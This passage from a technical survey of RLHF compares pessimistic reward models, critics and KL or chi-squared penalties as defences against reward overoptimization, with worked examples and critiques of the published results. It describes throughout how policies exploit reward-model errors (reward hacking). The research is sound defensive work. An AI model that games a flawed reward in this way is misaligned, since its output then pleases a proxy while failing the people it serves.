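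| AdvPO without reference replies | 36.5 / 33 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

Much of AdvPO's gain on TL;DR seems to come from the reference replies. AdvPO beats its own variant without them by about the same margin as it beats plain PPO, and its lead over PPO shrinks when PPO also uses the reference replies.

*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a Bayesian measure similar to AdvPO's. It starts from a normal prior over w, updates it on the comparisons, and takes the standard deviation of the resulting score, √(zᵀH⁻¹z). H sums over the feature differences between the chosen and rejected replies, whereas M sums over single replies. A comparison is informative only about features on which the two replies differ, so if both replies in every pair are equally polite, the weight on politeness remains uncertain under H but appears well covered under M.

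Distributional reward models output both a mean and a variance for each reply. *RewardUQ* classes this variance as noise in the judgments. More data would not remove it, and it can be small for a reply unlike anything in the data. Subtracting it mainly penalizes replies that people disagree about, which differs from pessimism about missing data.

### Training the score down

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do without any measure of uncertainty. Their method, PET, takes an ordinary reward model and trains it further to give low scores to the replies it would itself select, unless the human comparisons support those scores. Write V_r(π) for the average score that reward model r gives to policy π, L(r) for its loss on the comparisons, and π_r for best-of-n with r as the judge. PET minimizes

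V_r(π_r) − V_r(π_ref) + c · L(r),

where c sets how strongly the comparisons count. A smaller c makes the result more pessimistic.

Each training step draws n replies per prompt, finds the one that the current reward model r scores highest, and draws another reply from the reference policy. It then lowers the top reply's score relative to the other's while keeping the loss on the comparisons small. The adversarial policy needs no training, because no other way of choosing among the same n samples gets a higher r-score than picking the top reply. This removes the usual source of instability in adversarial training, where the policy and the reward model keep changing in response to each other.

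PET can in principle correct an error that an ensemble misses. Suppose the starting reward model gives the four example replies their mean scores. A sample of 64 replies contains D about 6% of the time, and D wins whenever it appears. PET then lowers D's score, even though all five models agreed on D, and nothing counteracts this if the comparisons never included a reply like it. But PET also lowers B's score whenever B wins, and only comparisons in B's favor keep that score up. If annotators tended to prefer replies like D, the comparisons would keep D's score up too.

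The theorem for PET concerns best-of-n with the fine-tuned reward model. It assumes that rewards lie between −R and R and that the true reward is one of the functions the reward model can represent. Let N be the number of comparisons. For any best-of-n policy π that the data cover, and with c chosen suitably, the true reward of the PET policy falls short of π's by at most

(1 + eᴿ)² · (K² + 1) · √(6 log(S/δ)) / (4√N),

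with probability at least 1 − δ. K measures how large a reward model's errors on π's replies can be relative to its errors on the training pairs. S is the number of reward models needed to approximate the whole class. As with lower bounds generally, the data have to cover one good policy, not every bad one.

The bound is more useful for its form than for its size. With R = 3, K = 1, 100,000 comparisons and log(S/δ) = 100, which is far too low for a neural network, the bound is about 17, even though the true gap can never exceed 6. One step of the proof also requires the fine-tuned model to be the most pessimistic choice against the final policy in particular. That holds if the model and policy form a saddle point, but a solution to the minimization need not give a saddle point when several policies tie for the highest score.

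Xu and colleagues tested PET on TL;DR with policies and reward models of 1 billion parameters, using a larger language model to judge the summaries against human-written ones. At n = 16, 32, 64 and 128, best-of-n with PET won 38.2%, 36.6%, 39.2% and 36.8% of comparisons, against 28.4%, 32.0%, 32.0% and 34.2% with the ordinary reward model. PET was better at every n, but the ordinary model was still improving at n = 128, so there was no overoptimization to prevent in this range.

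PPO was the more revealing test. The table gives win rates, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2) | 7.2% (192.6) |
| PET | 36.0% (11.6) | 40.8% (114.0) |

Removing the KL penalty ruined the policy trained on the ordinary reward model but not the one trained on PET, which still wrote good summaries even though it ended up far from the reference policy. The claim that a pessimistic reward model makes the KL penalty unnecessary is based on this result.

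However, the claim goes beyond the theorem. Best-of-64 can move at most about 3.2 nats from the policy it samples from, while the PPO policy moved 114. PET lowers scores only for replies that turn up in samples of 64, so it works on the much stranger replies that PPO can reach only if the lowered scores generalize to them. They did in this experiment, but the evidence is a win rate at the end of one pass of training, without a curve to show whether quality had already peaked or would fall later. By the standard used here, PET prevented collapse up to that endpoint, but nobody has shown what happens with further training.

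The gain over the ordinary recipe was also small on summarization. Averaged over two random seeds, PET without a KL penalty won 41.4% of comparisons with human summaries, while the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty won 40.5%. In direct comparisons between the two, PET won 57.2%. It won 51.2% against direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The results were better on a task of continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the true reward was known because the same model labeled the training data and scored the final outputs. PET averaged 96.1% positive sentiment, DPO 95.0% and ordinary PPO 92.0%, though PET's two seeds differed by several points.

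### Unfamiliarity as a warning

Reinforcement learning agents sometimes explore by seeking out situations that a small network predicts badly, a technique known as curiosity. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reverse it for best-of-n. They take the internal state of a frozen reward model after its first ten layers, T(x, y), and train a lighter network P to predict it from typical replies. The prediction error tends to be small for replies like those P learned from and large for others. Selection then uses

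r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

with both terms rescaled to have comparable spreads.

The policy, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, generated the typical replies by answering training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. This required no human labels. But it means the penalty measures how unusual a reply is for the policy, which is only a stand-in for whether the reply lies outside the reward model's training data.

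The experiments varied n from 1 to 512. They covered GSM8K, the harder problems of MATH-500 and the varied reasoning tasks of BigBench-Hard, always with the predictor trained on GSM8K. Each cell in the table below gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model only | Unfamiliarity penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
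| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as rising steadily with n, but their figures show it falling 1.5 points from its peak. It falls 2.3 points on MATH-500 and 7.5 on BigBench-Hard. The combined score therefore slows reward hacking but does not prevent it. Their headline gain of 15.5% is relative and compares the method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at n = 512. When both are measured at n = 512, the gain is 9.6 percentage points.

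On the two harder tests, the reward model was so bad that ignoring it altogether worked better than combining it with the penalty. Formatting may explain part of the improvement. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the required final line first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. In another, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th to first. The paper acknowledges that many replies to easy problems contain the right answer in the wrong format, so a penalty that favors the usual format raises measured accuracy without any better judgment of the mathematics.

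Accuracy at n = 512 was 81.0% when the predictor's target was the reward model's own features, but at most 74.9% when the target was a randomly initialized network, as in random network distillation, a related exploration technique. A more accurate predictor did slightly worse, apparently because it also learned to predict unusual replies well.

In the accompanying theorem, replies are normally distributed vectors whose true reward depends only on certain directions. The learned reward is right about those directions but also responds to irrelevant ones. If the penalty accurately measures movement in the irrelevant directions, the true reward of the reply chosen with it stays within a bounded distance of the best in the sample as n grows, while that best reward grows like √(2 log n). Ordinary best-of-n captures only a fixed fraction of the best reward, 71% if the relevant and irrelevant parts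 of the score vary equally. But its true reward still rises with n, which is also why ordinary noise failed to explain the falling curves of Gao and colleagues. The theorem therefore shows that the penalty helps in a setting without overoptimization.

### Filtering the features

Unfamiliarity is a better warning if the features capture what people care about. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, try to ensure this with a reward model called InfoRM, which uses an information bottleneck to turn each reply into a narrow, noisy internal code s before scoring it. The encoder outputs a normal distribution for s, and the scoring layers receive only a random draw from it. Training rewards correct predictions of human choices and penalizes the KL divergence between this distribution and a standard normal one. Keeping a detail of the reply in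 the code adds to the penalty, so training pushes the model to drop details that do not help predict preferences.

This alone is not pessimism, since InfoRM doesn't lower any uncertain score. The pessimistic part is an extra penalty, IBL, based on how far a reply's code lies from those of the reference policy's replies:

D(s) = √((s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)),

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the reference policy's codes. This is the Mahalanobis distance, and it closely resembles AdvPO's formula. AdvPO measures distance from the reward model's training replies, though, while IBL measures distance from what the reference policy usually produces. IBL is therefore partly a penalty on the policy, expressed in the reward model's features.

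The same distance gives a warning signal during training. If the codes are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so each reply can be given a p-value. The Mahalanobis outlier probability is the share of replies with p below 0.01. In training with an ordinary reward model, this share stayed low at first, then rose sharply as replies that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking appeared. Miao and colleagues found this pattern with four language models and fifteen datasets, and suggest using it to decide when to stop training. In an ordinary reward model's features, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably match the hacked replies. This casts some doubt on AdvPO, which relies on ordinary features, although its own tests found a link between uncertainty and error.

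With an ordinary reward model, win rates against the reference policy fell late in training. InfoRM removed this decline on helpfulness prompts but not on harmlessness prompts, where adding IBL kept training stable for the whole run. On harmlessness prompts, InfoRM without any penalty lost more often than it won against an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty, by 37.8% to 29.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 27.3% to 25.1% for Llama3-8B. With IBL, it won more often than it lost, by 33.9% to 27.1% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.1% to 18.8% for Llama3-8B.

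These experiments had no gold reward. GPT-4 judged the quality of replies and also decided which counted as hacked, so any blind spot in its judgment would affect both results. InfoRM also beat ensembles using WCO and UWO, but those ensembles seem to have been run without the small KL penalty that Coste and colleagues found they needed.

### How well calibrated are the estimates?

All these penalties depend on uncertainty being high where the score is wrong. *RewardUQ* tests this for four designs: ensembles of small scoring networks, ensembles of adapters, the Bayesian final layer, and dropout, which varies the predictions of a single network by randomly switching off parts of it. It trains them on three preference datasets of 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and evaluates them on RewardBench, a standard set of reply pairs with known preferences.

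The predicted preference probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 0.1 on average, and the error in the upper and lower bounds was below 0.01. The bound error is easy to keep low because it counts only bounds that fall on the wrong side of the observed frequency. A model that gave bounds of 0 and 1 for every pair would have an error of zero. *RewardUQ* therefore also ranks methods by how often their predictions are confidently right and confidently wrong.

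On that ranking, the Bayesian final layer did best in most settings, but the ensemble of small scoring networks beat it on one dataset. The starting model mattered more than the method. Designs that keep the network's features fixed did much better when that network had already been trained as a reward model, and did worse than the others when it was a general language model. Larger models gave diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence.

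None of this tests the estimates under optimization. RewardBench pairs are fixed, and averages over them can look good even if the reward model is confidently wrong about a few rare replies that strong optimization would find, like C and D in the four-reply example.

### What too much pessimism costs

Pessimism suppresses good replies that are also unusual. PET shows this most clearly. Adding a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model cut the win rate from 40.8% to 36.0%, below that of the ordinary reward model with the same kind of penalty. The policy could have improved by moving far from the reference policy, but the KL penalty prevented it. InfoRM shows a similar effect. On helpfulness prompts with Llama3-8B, the version with IBL beat the version with a KL penalty by 62.4% to 16.8%.

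Tuning the penalty's weight solves the problem only if good replies look more familiar to the reward model than bad ones. Suppose a single reward model scores replies A, B and D at 1.0, 1.9 and 3.0, with uncertainties of 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0. If we subtract λ times the uncertainty from each score, B wins when λ is between about 0.73 and 2.25. D wins below that range, and the plain reply A wins above it. Now suppose B is more original and has an uncertainty of 1.5. D then wins until λ reaches about 1.05 and A wins above that, so no value of λ selects B.

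## The value critic as the place for caution

A penalty on a finished reply doesn't identify which token caused the problem. Suppose the 40th token of a 300-token reply starts a strange passage unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The penalty arrives after token 300, and PPO needs many samples to trace the problem back to token 40. A pessimistic value critic can lower its forecast of future reward as soon as token 40 appears, which makes that token look bad even if the reward model would score the finished reply highly. The critic's forecasts also fall for earlier tokens that tend to lead to such a passage.

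The idea comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed record of past experience and cannot try anything new. *Learning to Trust Bellman Updates* (2025) describes two common ways to add pessimism in that field: lowering the critic's values or constraining the policy.

### Lowering the value of untried actions

Critics in this field usually predict Q(s, a), the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. Training repeatedly replaces each prediction with a Bellman backup,

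r(s, a) + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next actions),

where s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Each prediction therefore depends on the predictions one step later.

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain why backups go wrong with a fixed dataset. The backup uses the values of actions the policy would take next, but the critic was trained only on actions in the data. Since the policy is trained to maximize value, it drifts toward untried actions that the critic overrates. An agent that could act would try them and discover the error, but offline the error remains and backups carry it to earlier states. For example, if the critic overrates an action by 5 points and the policy always takes it, a discount factor γ of 0.95 still leaves an error of about 3 points ten steps earlier.

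Conservative Q-learning (CQL) adds a term to the critic's loss that pushes down the values of actions the policy favors and pushes up those of actions in the data. The loss is

α · (average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the data's actions) + ½ · (Q − backup)²,

where α sets the amount of pessimism. If the critic stores a separate number for every state and action, setting the derivative to zero gives

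new Q(s, a) = backup − α · (π(a|s) / π_data(a|s) − 1).

If an action makes up 1% of the data but 50% of the policy's choices, CQL lowers its estimated value by 49α. If an action makes up 50% of the data and 25% of the policy's choices, CQL raises its estimated value by 0.5α. As *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out, CQL may therefore overestimate actions that are common in the data. But the average adjustment over the policy's choices is never upward, and it is zero only when the policy matches the data.

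Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough α, the predicted value of the policy is at most its true value at every state in the data, with high probability. The more data there are, the smaller α can be. In the bound, penalties add up along the policy's future path, discounted by γ at each step, so a familiar action loses value if it leads to unfamiliar ones. The bound takes the rewards recorded in the data as correct, so it doesn't help if they are wrong. On many benchmark tasks, CQL earned two to five times the final return of earlier methods.

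RLHF is only partly offline. The policy generates new replies throughout training, so the critic can learn from them what score an unusual token leads to. But the reward model, which supplies that score, usually gets no new human judgments. A pessimistic critic therefore has to compensate for gaps in the reward model's data as well as its own.

### A floor for unfamiliar tokens

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, propose a critic of this kind. Their method, Behavior-Supported Policy Optimization (BSPO), starts from the behavior policy β(a|s), the distribution of next tokens in the reward model's training replies. A token is supported if β gives it a probability above zero. BSPO changes the Bellman backup to

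new Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · (average of Q(s′, a′) over the policy's next tokens), if β(a|s) > 0

new Q(s, a) = Q_min, otherwise.

Q_min is the lowest possible total reward, r_min / (1 − γ). CQL lowers values by varying amounts, whereas BSPO assigns Q_min to every unsupported token.

For example, at one point in a reply, the policy might choose a supported token 90% of the time, leading to a proxy reward of 1.9, and an unsupported token 10% of the time, leading to a proxy reward of 3.0. With no discounting and a floor of −15, the critic's values are as follows.

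| | Ordinary critic | BSPO critic |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the token | 2.01 | 0.21 |
| Advantage of the supported token | −0.11 | +1.69 |
| Advantage of the unsupported token | +0.99 | −15.21 |

The ordinary critic makes the unsupported token more likely, while the BSPO critic makes it less likely. The lower forecast of 0.21 also counts against the preceding token.

This reduction is temporary. As the policy stops choosing the unsupported token, the forecast rises to 1.9, the value an ordinary critic would predict for the new policy. In general, a supported token loses value only to the extent that the policy might choose an unsupported one later, so once that chance is zero, all supported tokens have their ordinary values. Penalties in the reward model often persist, since most of them also lower the reward for familiar replies.

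The convergence theorem builds on this. Applying the new backup to two different sets of values shrinks the largest gap between them by at least a factor of γ, because unsupported tokens get the same floor in both. Repeated backups therefore converge to a single set of values. No supported token is worth less than the floor, so a policy that always takes the highest-valued token needs only supported ones. Training is then ordinary policy improvement with a smaller vocabulary. The policy's expected learned reward rises at every step until it is the highest achievable with only supported tokens. The theorem does not directly guarantee anything about true quality.

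### The training loop

BSPO needs an estimate of β, which Dai and colleagues get from the reward model. Engineers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's next-token layer with a scoring layer. Dai and colleagues' version, ScoreLM, keeps both layers. Its training minimizes the usual preference loss plus 0.01 times the next-token prediction loss on the replies in the preference data. ScoreLM predicted preferences about as well as a standard reward model at all three sizes tested, and it adds very little memory or computation to PPO.

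Each training step then goes as follows.

1. The policy writes a batch of replies, and ScoreLM scores each one at its last token. A KL penalty applies at every token.
2. PPO computes advantages from these rewards and the critic's forecasts, and updates the policy.
3. ScoreLM checks the probability of every token under β. If it is above 0.0001, the critic's target for the state after that token is the ordinary one. Otherwise, the target is −15.
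4. The critic trains on these targets.

BSPO therefore supplements the KL penalty. Combining penalties on values with constraints on the policy is common in offline learning. *Sample-Efficient Policy Constraint Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning based on Sample Filtering* (2025) notes that the value penalties are usually less strict, because they don't restrict the policy's actions directly.

### What the experiments found

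Dai and colleagues first tested whether the reward model is less accurate on replies that contain unsupported tokens. They paired each reply generated during a PPO run with the initial model's reply to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the PPO reply contained only supported tokens, but on 58.10% when it contained an unsupported one (chance is 50%). Two repeat runs gave 71.56% against 62.25% and 74.81% against 59.01%. Part of the gap may have another cause, because unsupported replies were more common later in training, when the policy had also been optimized for longer toward replies that the proxy overrates.

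The main experiment used a gold model with 8 billion parameters, a policy with 7 billion, and proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion. Each proxy was trained on 30,000 comparisons labeled by the gold model. The five baselines were PPO without a KL penalty, PPO with one, ensembles of four reward models with WCO and with UWO, and constrained PPO. Constrained PPO uses trial runs to find the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaks, then tries to hold the proxy reward there.

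With BSPO, both proxy and gold reward rose throughout training for all three proxies, and the gold reward ended higher than with any baseline. Most of the baselines overoptimized. Constrained PPO kept the proxy reward near its target, but the gold reward kept changing, which suggests that the proxy score alone is a poor guide to when to stop training. BSPO's gold reward also had not fallen at KL distances where KL-penalized PPO's had. By the standard used here, BSPO prevented overoptimization over the range tested, but that range was only about 200 training steps.

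BSPO still avoided overoptimization when 15% of the proxy's training labels were wrong, although every method did worse. It also avoided overoptimization on a second dataset, AlpacaFarm, where a less accurate proxy made PPO and WCO overoptimize sooner. Floors from −10 to −25 gave similar curves.

Another test used a reward model trained on the original preference data, and GPT-4o judged the replies in place of humans. The table shows how often each method's replies beat the initial model's.

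| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| WCO | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

Only BSPO improved between the two checkpoints. But two checkpoints cannot show whether its quality would fall later, and this test did not include PPO with a KL penalty, which would have been the most useful comparison.

### Where the theorem stops applying

The theorem defines an unsupported token as one with zero probability. A language model computes probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token a nonzero probability, so no token meets this definition. The training loop therefore treats tokens with a probability below 0.0001 as unsupported. Thresholds down to 0.000001 worked about as well, but the model improved more slowly at 0.001, perhaps because the test flagged ordinary tokens, and at 0.0000001, perhaps because it missed strange ones.

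A per-token threshold also does little to ensure that the whole reply is likely under β. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.01 each all pass easily, but the reply they form has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the reward model's training data may contain nothing like it. The opposite error, treating a reply that β would produce as unsupported, is also likely when replies are long. If the tokens below the threshold have a combined probability of 0.5% at each step, 78% of 300-token replies drawn from β itself contain at least one. Dai and colleagues add that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported reply at all.

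Another problem is that the theorem uses only the forecast immediately after a token to evaluate it, while PPO usually blends in later forecasts and the reply's actual reward when it computes advantages. A weight w sets the blend, from 0 (only the immediate forecast) to 1 (only the actual reward). In the example above, the forecast after the unsupported token is −15, but the reply goes on to earn 3.0. If the next token is supported, this 18-point recovery raises the unsupported token's advantage to −15.21 + 18w. At w = 0.95, a common setting, that is +1.89, which is higher than the supported token's +1.69, so the floor no longer works.

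This calculation assumes a critic that fits its targets perfectly. In the actual runs, BSPO kept unsupported tokens rare, while their number rose sharply as the other methods overoptimized. The critic's low forecasts may have carried over to later tokens, or w, which the published settings don't give, may have been lower. This weight is the first thing to check when reimplementing BSPO.

Even a perfect implementation would not correct the reward model's errors on supported replies. The proxy still disagreed with the gold model on about a quarter of the supported pairs. The theorem guarantees that the method finds the supported reply with the highest learned reward, but that reward may well be one of the errors. Dai and colleagues accept this limit and assume a well-trained reward model.

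In the four-reply example, suppose the reward is the mean of the five models' scores. If C and D each need a token absent from the data, BSPO gives both the floor value and picks B, so it rejects D even though all five models overrate it. If D contains only tokens found in the data, it keeps its score of 3.0 and BSPO picks it. If only D contains an unseen token, BSPO picks C, which scores 2.0 against 1.9 for B. An ensemble using WCO or UWO would reject C whatever tokens it contains, so BSPO and the ensemble catch different errors.

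BSPO also rejects B if B's better wording includes a single unseen token. In offline reinforcement learning, *Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by separating beneficial unseen actions from harmful ones. The actions it classes as beneficial have higher Q-values, but those values come from the learned critic. High Q-values would be weak evidence in RLHF, where the critic also predicts a high value for an overrated bad reply.

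Dai and colleagues still consider support a better boundary than distance from the reference policy. *LASER* (2026) describes the same trade-off offline, where a distance penalty can fail to exclude unseen actions or hold back improvement, depending on the distance used. BSPO lets the policy move far from its starting point as long as it uses familiar tokens, which is an advantage only if familiar tokens are a good sign of familiar replies.

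### Discounting uncertain values

An alternative is to measure the critic's uncertainty and reduce its values accordingly. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, does this with an ensemble of five critics and three simulated human annotators. The method, UARD, chooses actions by the score

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h)),

where μ is the critics' mean value, σ_m is the disagreement among critics, σ_h is the disagreement among annotators, and the other symbols are weights. With λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5, an action worth 4 with both uncertainties equal to 1 gets a score of 1.33.

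Dividing works as pessimism only when values are positive. An action with a value of −4 and the same uncertainties scores −1.33, so uncertainty makes it look better. Singha's proof that uncertainty lowers the score assumes that μ is positive. Another theorem shows that learning converges when the weight that discounts each reward is fixed, but UARD's weights depend on critics that change during training. Neither result concerns the true reward.

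The link to true reward depends on a separate assumption that the average size of the reward error is at most some increasing function of the two uncertainties. This bound is useful only if it is small when both uncertainties are small. That condition fails for Reply D, because the models agree closely but are wrong.

The main tests used gridworlds, where an agent moves between squares toward a goal worth 10. Trap squares give an observed reward of 4 but count against the true objective. The table shows trap visits over the last 100 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid with three traps. DQN is a standard form of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

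| Method | Trap visits | Mean observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 4,290 | 165.9 |
| CQL | 4,367 | 169.0 |
| UARD | 274 | 1.2 |

CQL did no better than DQN, which makes sense because CQL lowers the values of actions missing from the data, and the reward errors here were at traps the agents visited constantly. UARD did better because it also used annotator disagreement, but the experiment built that signal in by giving one simulated annotator noise with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 elsewhere. On the smallest grid, discounting by critic disagreement alone still cut trap visits from 16.2 to 4, so the built-in signal does not explain the whole effect.

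UARD also avoided traps without clearly learning the task. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, exactly the return for wandering for all 40 permitted steps without reaching the goal. The reported observed return of 9.1 is hard to reconcile with this. The reported gap between the two returns is also inconsistent, at 3.2 when they differ by 13.1. On the 10 × 10 grid, UARD earned 1.2, while walking straight to the goal would have earned about 8.

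Singha also tested UARD on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated walking tasks in the MuJoCo physics engine. On Walker2d, ordinary PPO and soft actor-critic reached returns of about 350, which Singha attributes to exploiting flaws in the simulation. UARD stayed near 110, close to the 108 of a separate policy trained to avoid jerky movements, but similar returns do not show that the two policies walked in a similar way. Singha reports results for CQL only in the gridworld. None of these experiments involved a language model.

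### Training without a critic

GRPO has no critic to make pessimistic. It compares each reply's score with those of other replies to the same prompt, and gives every token in a reply the same advantage. Omitting the critic saves memory and removes its errors as a source of reward hacking. But without value estimates partway through a reply, GRPO can't use Bellman backups to spread pessimism about an unusual token to the tokens before it.

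BSPO's test for unfamiliar tokens would still work, because it needs only β. A team could lower a reply's score for each unsupported token, but the penalty would then apply equally to every token in the finished reply, including the ordinary ones. A large penalty also distorts the group's mean. If one reply in eight drops to −15 and the rest score between 1.0 and 1.9, the mean is below zero, so training makes all seven others more likely, even the plain ones. Alternatively, the team could block or penalize the unsupported tokens directly, which would be a constraint on the policy. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* re-implemented BSPO for a comparison built around a GRPO variant, with mixed results.

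That paper's own method, SignCert-PO, shows another way to add pessimism after scoring, by adjusting the advantage itself. It is based on the idea that the most damaging errors are those that give a bad reply a positive advantage. For each reply, it calculates how small a change in the reward model's final layer would flip the advantage's sign. It then multiplies the advantage A by

1 − ε · ‖h − h̄‖ / |A|,

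where h is the reply's feature vector, h̄ is the group's average and ε sets the amount of pessimism. With ε = 0.2, an advantage of 1 shrinks to 0.8 for a reply at distance 1 from the group's average and to 0.2 at distance 4. At distance 6 it becomes −0.2, so training makes that reply less likely. Like a pessimistic critic, this changes how strongly training reinforces a reply without changing the reward model. But it still judges the reply as a whole, so it cannot pick out the token where things went wrong.

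## The policy as the place for caution: penalties for leaving the reference model

Pessimism in the reward model or the critic needs a signal that marks unreliable estimates, and each signal so far misses some errors. Keeping the policy close to the reference model doesn't require such a signal. Annotators mostly compare replies that the reference model gives often, so the reward should be roughly right for those. A policy that keeps giving such replies can't exploit reward errors on other replies, even if nobody knows where those errors are.

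### What the KL penalty settles on

The usual limit is the KL penalty, and the formula given earlier for the best policy under it takes only a few steps to derive. For one prompt, let Z be the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's replies, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward turns the training objective into

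β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on π, and it reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. The best policy therefore multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Raising a reply's reward by one point multiplies its odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by 148 at β = 0.2.

The table applies the formula to the four example replies, with the mean of the five models' scores as the reward.

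| β | A (plain) | B (better) | C (fools three) | D (fools all five) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 74.5% | 25.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 1.19 |
| 1 | 54.1% | 44.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 31.8% | 64.6% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.44 |
| 0.2 | 1.6% | 49.1% | 1.3% | 48.0% | 0.41 |
| Limit at 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | −1 |

The true reward peaks at about 1.46, near β = 0.42. This is well below B's 1.8 because a β low enough to make B dominate also raises the probability of D. The penalty determines where optimization stops but doesn't correct the faulty reward, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that β mainly determines where a run settles on a fixed curve.

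He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, make the same point by comparing two samples. Under the formula, the ratio of their probabilities is

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = (π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) · exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If the reference policy gives two responses equally often, the reward alone decides which one becomes more common. The penalty can't correct the reward if it ranks them wrongly, and isn't needed if it ranks them correctly. In work on image generators, He et al. therefore apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of samples in each batch with the least trustworthy rewards, which are those the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do. This frees most samples from the penalty, but the method again depends on a signal to warn when rewards are untrustworthy.

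### Rare replies with enormous scores

The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a reply is under the policy than under the reference model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that this penalty is too small to prevent reward hacking if a few replies have extreme scores. Their result concerns heavy-tailed rewards, for which the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

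Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, some policy reaches any given average reward while staying as close to the reference policy in KL divergence as you like. For example, suppose the chance that a reference reply scores above t is 1/t², so one reply in 100 million scores above 10,000. A policy that gives such replies once in 1,000 times, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, raises its average reward by about 20 points with a KL divergence of only about 0.01 nats. If it instead gives replies that score above a million once in 100,000 times, the gain is the same but the divergence falls to about 0.00015 nats.

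If the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors and the true reward is light-tailed, a small KL divergence can't change the true reward much. The proxy reward can then grow without limit while the policy gets no better than the reference policy. The theorem therefore describes wasted training rather than a collapse in quality, although the paper calls the result catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

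Light tails give the opposite result if the errors are also independent of the true reward and the true reward has no upper limit. The optimal policy's true reward then grows without limit as β approaches zero, so a weak penalty does no lasting harm. But independence is a strong assumption. Replies C and D violate it because they are the worst replies and the reward model overrates them most.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, except that Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible.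 The best one they found was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would diverge from the reference model by about 13 nats, while the average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

These tests measure the tail of the reward, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of its errors. A future reward model could also differ. Even with heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues think the failure is less likely under an ordinary penalty than in setups that hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. A bounded reward rules out the failure. They also conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does with flawed rewards.

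### A steeper charge for rare replies

Chi-squared divergence uses the probability ratio itself instead of its logarithm:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = (average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's replies) − 1.

A policy that always gives B has a KL divergence of 1.4 nats and a χ² of 3, while one that always gives D has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a χ² of 999. Switching from B to D therefore multiplies the KL divergence by 5 but χ² by 333. In the heavy-tailed example, χ² is about 100 whether the policy uses replies scoring above 10,000 or above a million, so using more extreme replies no longer reduces the penalty.

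Chi-squared divergence also limits how much a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate as the policy moves. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error over the policy's replies ≤ √((1 + χ²) · average squared error over the reference policy's replies).

In the four-reply example, the root-mean-square error over reference replies is 0.23. For a policy that always gives B, the bound is 0.47 and the actual error is 0.1. For a policy that always gives D, the bound is 7.4 and the actual error is 4. KL divergence gives no such bound unless we also assume something about the size of the largest errors.

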